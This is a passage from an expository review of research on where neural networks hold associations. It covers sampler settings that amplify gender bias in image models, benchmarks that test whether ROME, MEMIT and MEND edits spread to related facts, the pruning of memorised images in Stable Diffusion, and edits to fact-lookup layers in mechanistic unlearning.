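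The amount of bias also depends on the sampler, the procedure that repeatedly calls the trained network to turn noise into an image. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models fixed and varied only the sampler's settings. They tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased images. The share of images that followed the biased pattern, such as male surgeons and female nurses, rose or fell depending on the settings.

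One setting is the guidance scale w, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the sampler combines two estimates of how to make the image more probable, one with the prompt c and one without it:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x \mid c) + w\,\big[s(x \mid c) - s(x)\big].$$

A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes images for this prompt from images in general. Samplers draw each image with probability approximately proportional to p(x | c)^{1+w} / p(x)^w. As an invented example, suppose that images for "doctor" would show men 70% of the time, and images in general 50%. With w = 1, the relative probabilities become 0.7²/0.5 = 0.98 for men and 0.3²/0.5 = 0.18 for women, so about 84% of doctors would be men. A setting outside the model's weights could therefore turn a moderate skew into a strong one.

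The other settings are the number of steps, the numerical method and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. Roos and colleagues hypothesised that less deterministic sampling would produce more of the rarer images and so reduce bias.

The same change to the same component can also succeed or fail depending on when it acts. In the sequences shown in *LightFair*, gender was still almost impossible to make out after the first 30% of denoising. If the debiased text encoder took over too late, the features had already formed and the bias stayed about as high as in the unedited model. Zaleska's team likewise began steering only once the probes were clearly better than guessing.

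Some apparent amplification may also come from the prompts. According to Roos and colleagues, Seshadri and colleagues compared gender ratios in Stable Diffusion's images with those in its training data, and found that much of the apparent amplification disappeared once they accounted for the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts.

### Why a successful correction does not reveal the origin

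Editing the token embedding, the text encoder or cross-attention has reduced gender bias in versions of Stable Diffusion, and so has steering in the bottleneck or in self-attention. These results are compatible if a change at any of these sites can shift the gender proportions in the generated images.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose that each random starting point gives a number u, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model draws a woman if u + b is above zero. Here b is the sum of all the pushes towards women or men, from the word's embedding, the text encoder, cross-attention and the rest of the network. The share of women is then

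$$F = \Phi(b),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 4% of women among CEOs in Orgad's tests corresponds to b = −1.75. Adding 1.75 anywhere brings the share to 50%, whichever component made b negative in the first place.

The toy model also suggests why the same strength of push does not suit every profession. Lawyers, at 28.8% women, have b = −0.56, so the push that balances CEOs would make 88% of lawyers women. In a real network, any component between the prompt and the finished image may be able to offset a push from another, though the components' effects do not simply add up.

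This also explains how TIME and UCE can work by editing cross-attention, although causal tracing found little effect there. Tracing restored one layer at a time, whereas these edits change all 16 together. Tracing also tested attributes that the caption named. Its weak result therefore does not rule out a role for cross-attention in gender defaults, though the edits could succeed even if the defaults originate elsewhere.

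To find where the skew originates, researchers would need to make comparable changes at several sites in one model, using the same data, optimisation and timing. They would also have to separate the skew shared by all professions from the skew specific to each, because P2 shows that a general skew can arise without any text. A difference between CEOs and nurses, however, has to depend on the words in the prompt.

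## Does a local edit change the association or only one way of reaching it?

An edit to a fact may only outweigh the old answer on the prompts the editor had in mind, as may a push that balances an image model's pictures of CEOs. If the edited matrix held the association, the edit should also change whatever the model derives from that association. Researchers can test this without knowing where the model stores anything, by asking it questions that were not used to make the edit.

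### Moving a landmark

Suppose an edit makes a model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" when asked which city the Space Needle is in. Some of the model's other answers should then change too, and others should stay the same.

| Question | Answer after a consistent edit |
|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | France |
| Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands? | The mayor of Paris |
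| Which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris |
| How tall is the Space Needle? | 184 metres, as before |
| Where is Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark? | Seattle, as before |
| Which famous towers stand in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle |

The last question reverses the edited fact. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A" (the reversal curse), so a wrong answer there does not show that the edit failed to change the forward association.

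Some consequences of an edit have no settled answer. If the tower is now in Paris, the 1962 World's Fair may or may not have taken place there too. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty with an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 basketball award to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the model should also place Miller in Jordan's team. Benchmarks therefore test only consequences that follow from a fixed rule.

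### Consequences of one fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built such a benchmark, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with hand-written rules for 54 relations. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model could already produce the other facts needed, so a wrong answer could not result from a failed edit or a missing background fact.

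The table gives the percentage of correct answers in GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three sets of facts. MEND is an editing method that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes.

| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower's country | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Composition from the edited subject | The mayor of the tower's city | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
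| Composition through another subject | The city of the World's Fair tower | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | The tower's height | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row measures damage, using questions the model answered correctly before the edit. After the edit, it got about six in ten of them wrong. One likely reason is that ROME's key represents only the subject, so a question about the tower's height produces nearly the same key and receives nearly the whole correction. This cannot be the full explanation, because MEND uses no such key and did slightly worse.

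Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting, so the edits were not tied to one string of words. Logical generalisation varied much more. With ROME in GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts that depend on the edited one. These subjects may also appear so often in the training data that the model has memorised many of the consequences separately.

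They also classified 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. Only 20.5% to 27% of these were the old answer, depending on the model. The rest were responses like "unknown", different wrong answers or unrelated text. If the edit had changed only one route to the fact, the old answer should have been more common. The sample probably understates how often the models gave the old answer, since on some questions it was correct and so could not appear among the errors. An edit to one matrix seems to disturb other routes to the fact more often than it redirects them.

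The models could draw many of these conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the random facts, LLaMA (7B) averaged 82.5% across the tests with this method and 48.7% with ROME.

### Questions that need several facts

A second benchmark from the same year gave even lower scores. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the questions in *MQuAKE* from chains of two to four facts. For example, they edited a model to change the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, then asked it who was married to the prime minister. A model passed if it correctly answered any of three wordings of a question. They corrected the benchmark in 2024 because some of its edits contradicted others, and the table gives the corrected results for GPT-J.

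| Measure | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts recalled | – | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| Chains with every single fact recalled | 100% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Multi-step questions answered | 40.5% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| The same, when the model writes out its steps | 39.5% | 19.9% | 11.8% |

The two editors should be compared with the unedited model's score of 40.5%, because that model often failed to combine facts even when it knew all of them. Editing still removed more than four-fifths of that success.

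Having the model write out the steps helped, especially after editing with ROME. The model then names the prime minister before it looks up the spouse, so it needs the edited fact in a form close to the one used for the edit. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods were "hard coding" new facts by changing weights locally.

The contrast was sharper for real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of state. With either of the two editors that rely on causal tracing, GPT-J recalled every new fact, but its success on multi-step questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. With MEND, it fell to 16.0%. When the model wrote out its steps, it scored 38.2% after MEND's edits, compared with 46.8% unedited. MEND therefore did better than the other two editors here, although it had done worse on composition in RippleEdits.

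Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping the new facts in a list outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into steps and check each answer against the list. GPT-J then answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes, nearly as many as before editing.

Later work continues to address both problems. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) still uses ROME and MEMIT as baselines on MQuAKE, in three models with about six or seven billion parameters. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences, calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

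### Why a change may not spread

One possible reason is that the model stores the consequence as a separate association. Its training text may often have described the Space Needle as an American landmark, so the model could give the country without inferring it from the city. Changing the city would then leave the country unchanged, even if the edit had changed the only copy of the link to Seattle.

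The order of the layers can also prevent an edit from affecting an indirect question. The question about the tower built for the World's Fair never names the Space Needle. If GPT-J identifies the tower only at layer 15, that information never passes through the matrix that ROME edits in layer 6. To retrieve the city, the model needs a second copy of the association in a later layer, which the edit has not changed.

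The question about the mayor names the tower, so this problem may not arise. But ROME optimised the new value to produce the word "Paris" at the end of a particular kind of prompt. The value may do that without giving the middle layers a representation of Paris that they can use to find its mayor.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J on 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. It also varies which layers receive the edit and how many redundant edits they get. The order-of-layers explanation also fits the small models that Niu trained, where edits carried over to two-step questions far more often if later steps reread the same memory.

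*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the spread of an edit to the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and the related one. Facts with similar gradients respond to the same small weight changes, so editing one tends to change the other. A logical connection alone does not guarantee that an edit will spread.

If an edited model fails a multi-step question, the edit did not change everything the model uses to answer that question, though the edited matrix may still have held one copy of the association.

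### When edits accumulate

Even a small side effect can matter if an editor repeats it thousands of times. Let edit i have the key k_i and the correction d_i, which is the new value minus the matrix's output just before that edit. If ROME makes n edits to one matrix with the same covariance, the output for any other key k becomes

$$W_n k = W_0 k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(k)\, d_i,$$

where s_i(k) is the share of correction i that reaches k. As an invented example, suppose that each share is 0.02 and that all the corrections have the same length but unrelated directions. After 10,000 edits, their sum is typically about 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 times as long as one full correction. An association that nobody meant to change has then moved further than a deliberate edit would have moved it. Earlier edits suffer too, because ROME's covariance does not protect their keys. This helps explain why GPT-J lost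 most of its new and old facts after 10,000 ROME edits in the 2022 experiments.

Inserting many facts together avoids some of this interference, but the multi-step failures remain. When Zhong and colleagues used MEMIT to insert the edits for 3,000 MQuAKE questions at once, GPT-J's success rate when writing out its steps fell from 11.8% to 5.4%. For 1,868 real changes, the rate fell from 4.8% to zero.

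Nishi and colleagues looked inside a model for the cause of such damage. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each in a different random order. Each fact linked an entity to a neighbour up to four places away in one of the rings, clockwise or anticlockwise. The three rings, four distances and two directions gave 24 relations. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. When they plotted its internal representations of the entities, the rings were visible.

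In this world, giving one entity a new right-hand neighbour should also change the facts about entities two, three and four places away. When Nishi and colleagues changed single facts with ROME, the rings became distorted and sometimes disappeared, an effect they call representation shattering. The damage extended to entities that the edit did not mention, and the model became worse at recalling facts and inferring new ones. The damage was greater when the old and new answers were further apart on the ring.

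Nishi and colleagues saw similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week, which also form a ring, and preliminary signs of them for countries and their cities. However, rings are an unusually demanding case, because an item's place in a tightly ordered ring has far more consequences than a tower's location. They also present shattering as a hypothesis about the cause. Overlapping keys could both distort the rings and make the answers wrong, without the distortion causing the wrong answers. In either case, the edited matrix also helps to represent entities unrelated to the edit, so changing a small set of weights can have wide effects.

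### Copied images

Some captions make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training image almost exactly. This is an extreme association, between one caption and one image, and it seems a good candidate for being stored in a small part of the model.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied captions that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a training image. They looked for neurons in the cross-attention value layers that responded unusually strongly to such a caption, then kept only those they had to switch off to stop the copying. For exact copies, the median was four neurons. One neuron was enough for 28 captions, and five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of the exact copies.

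Switching these neurons off lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09 (researchers count anything above 0.7 as a copy). Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. When the model copied only part of an image, such as a repeated background, the median number of neurons was 21.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, searched the second matrix of the feed-forward layers instead. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of its input, then removed the weights that scored highly for memorised captions and higher for those captions than for an empty prompt. The selected weights made up less than 1% of the total in any layer and step because the method considered only the top 1% in each row. Different groups of captions led to largely the same weights,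 which suggests that many memorised images depend on shared weights rather than each being stored separately.

Hintersdorf and Struppek later helped lead a study that challenged both results, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether the pruned models could still produce the images from inputs other than the original captions. The table gives the percentage of images that a model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

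| Model and input | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, original caption | 98% | 100% |
| NeMo pruning, original caption | 20% | 6% |
| NeMo pruning, other inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Feed-forward pruning, original caption | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward pruning, other inputs | 72% | 53% |

The same test produced at most 2% of images that the model had not memorised, so the inputs were not simply supplying the pictures. The result therefore shows that pruning had not removed the memorised images, but not that a user would come across them by chance, because the inputs were specially constructed text vectors rather than ordinary prompts.

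Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. As further evidence, they constructed 100 inputs that all led to the same image and found that the resulting activations differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised images. This is weak evidence for NeMo's layers, which process only the text, because different text vectors will generally give different outputs there, whatever image results. In the feed-forward layers, which also process the image, the activations for one image differed slightly less, but still substantially. All these comparisons come from the first denoising step, before an image has formed.

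The pruning methods also selected different weights for different inputs that led to the same image. For the feed-forward method, the overlap (the number of weights selected for both inputs divided by the number selected for either) was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons. It was above 0.8 in the other layers, partly because layers with no selected neurons counted as perfect agreement. NeMo selected neurons in four of the seven layers it searched, while the feed-forward method selected weights in all of its layers.

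Hintersdorf and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. This distinction explains much of the dispute. Removing a trigger stops the caption from producing the image, but another input can still produce it by a different route. The image might still depend on a limited set of later weights, and the 2026 experiments do not rule this out.

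Training the whole model worked much better than pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained it to respond to many inputs for each image with similar but not identical pictures. Other inputs then recovered only 2% of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in 2.0, with no loss of general image quality. Training small added matrices did not work. But unlike pruning, the successful method changed every weight and learned from many inputs per image. Running the same training on a selected region would show whether the number of inputs or the number of weights made the difference.

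### Editing where the model looks a fact up

The best evidence for choosing where to edit comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of site. Output-based methods such as causal tracing select components that strongly affect the final answer, including some that only extract information already present and turn it into a word. Fact-lookup layers come earlier and add the information about the subject.

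If an edit changes only how a model extracts a fact, the model may still hold the old fact in its internal states and express it when the question has a different format. According to Guo and colleagues, Patil and colleagues recovered the old answers to edited facts in 2023, both from a model's intermediate states and by rephrasing the prompts.

Guo and colleagues edited Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using facts about which sport 1,567 athletes played: basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the feed-forward layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few classes, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then picked the feed-forward layers that affect it most through those components.

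They made the edits by ordinary training, restricted to the chosen components, with the number of trainable weights matched between the lookup layers and the traced components. They changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes and then tested the models in two ways that the training had not covered:

- In multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer far more often than edits elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40 percentage points.
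- After retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, the models edited at traced sites recovered up to 63% of the old answers for the other half. With edits to the lookup layers, they recovered about 20%.

The classifier results matched these tests. After edits at traced sites, the classifiers could still identify the old sport from early layers almost perfectly, while edits to the lookup layers removed much more of that information. For the sports facts, this check is partly circular because the researchers had used the same kind of classifier to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem.

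The advantage varied by task. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most locations worked about equally well, although the lookup layers were slightly better on multiple choice. On CounterFact, the lookup layers did best on multiple choice, but retraining brought back almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited. Making 64 CounterFact edits in four successive rounds of 16, rather than all at once, made them slightly more robust on multiple choice, so a few rounds of editing need not cause the damage seen after thousands.

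These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the location of an edit may matter little for the edited prompt but more when the question changes or someone tries to restore the old fact. The lookup layers also resemble the early feed-forward site that ROME edits, so the results are evidence against using tracing to choose components more than against editing that site.

Guo and colleagues made a comparison close to the one missing from the planted-knowledge experiments, but they used ordinary models, in which nobody knows where the knowledge is actually stored.
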